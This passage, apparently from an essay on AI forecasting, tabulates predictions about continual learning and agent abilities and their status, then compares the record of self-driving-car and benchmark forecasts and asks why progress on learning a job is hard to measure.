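| Douglas | The same, if it means reliable weight learning | End of 2026 | Shared updates at Cursor, a new platform from Trajectory, no proof of lasting learning | Not met |
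| Douglas | The same, if it means human-level learning | End of 2026 | Patel still has no AI editor | Not met |
| Mowshowitz | Skills and context clearly good enough | End of 2026 or February 2027 | Main method in products, but researchers disagree about whether it is enough | Right about the method, not clear |
| Lambert | Memory starts to seem magical | February 2027 | Some users are impressed | Open, a matter of opinion |
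| Douglas and Bricken | Reliable computer use, such as doing the taxes | End of 2026 | Best agent completed 23.3% of long professional jobs | Probably missed |
| Patel | A small firm's taxes from start to finish | Even odds by 2028 | As above | Open |
| Kokotajlo | Flexible learning on the job | Even odds by end of 2028 | Anthropic's models improving 1.9 times as fast, people still in charge | Open, still plausible |
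| Patel | Learns any white-collar job like a person | Even odds by 2032 | Early products, no full solution | Open, he now expects it sooner |
| Karpathy | An agent worth hiring like an intern | About 2035 | Coding agents much better, continual learning still unsolved | Open |

### What the record of other forecasts can tell us

People who predicted self-driving cars were often years too early. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but that didn't happen. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. That hadn't come true by September, apparently not even at Anthropic. But Karpathy stopped typing code himself about three months later, so for at least one programmer Amodei's forecast was only months late.

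Other forecasters have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, reported in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Karpathy's dismissal of coding agents in October 2025 wasn't a forecast, but plans for the following year based on it would have been wrong by Christmas.

Neither self-driving cars nor benchmarks are a suitable comparison for an agent that has to learn a job, although forecasters can cite the cars to support a long wait and the benchmarks to support a short one. The cars may make the wait look too long, at least for work that a colleague can check.

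Benchmarks may make the wait for continual learning look shorter than it is. In a November 2025 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy wrote that to practise a task, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic score. Benchmarks usually meet these conditions, and so do many programming tasks. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, used a method of Karpathy's on Liquid, company software that hundreds of people had been improving for 20 years. About 120 automated experiments made it 53% faster, with 974 tests used to check that it still worked.

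An editor's first six months at a podcast meet none of Karpathy's conditions, because nobody can restart the channel, each attempt takes months, and the score depends on the taste of Patel and his audience. Researchers can automate work on the parts of the problem that a program can score, such as how many of twenty facts a model retains. If the rest is hard to score this way, experts could keep underestimating progress on benchmarks while agents remain poor at learning a job.

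The lack of an agreed test for continual learning also distorts the record, because wrong forecasts about it are much harder to identify than wrong forecasts about cars. Musk's forecast had a route and a deadline, so everyone can count it as a miss. Douglas can reasonably say that he is satisfied with what agents do today, and nobody can prove him wrong without an agreed test.
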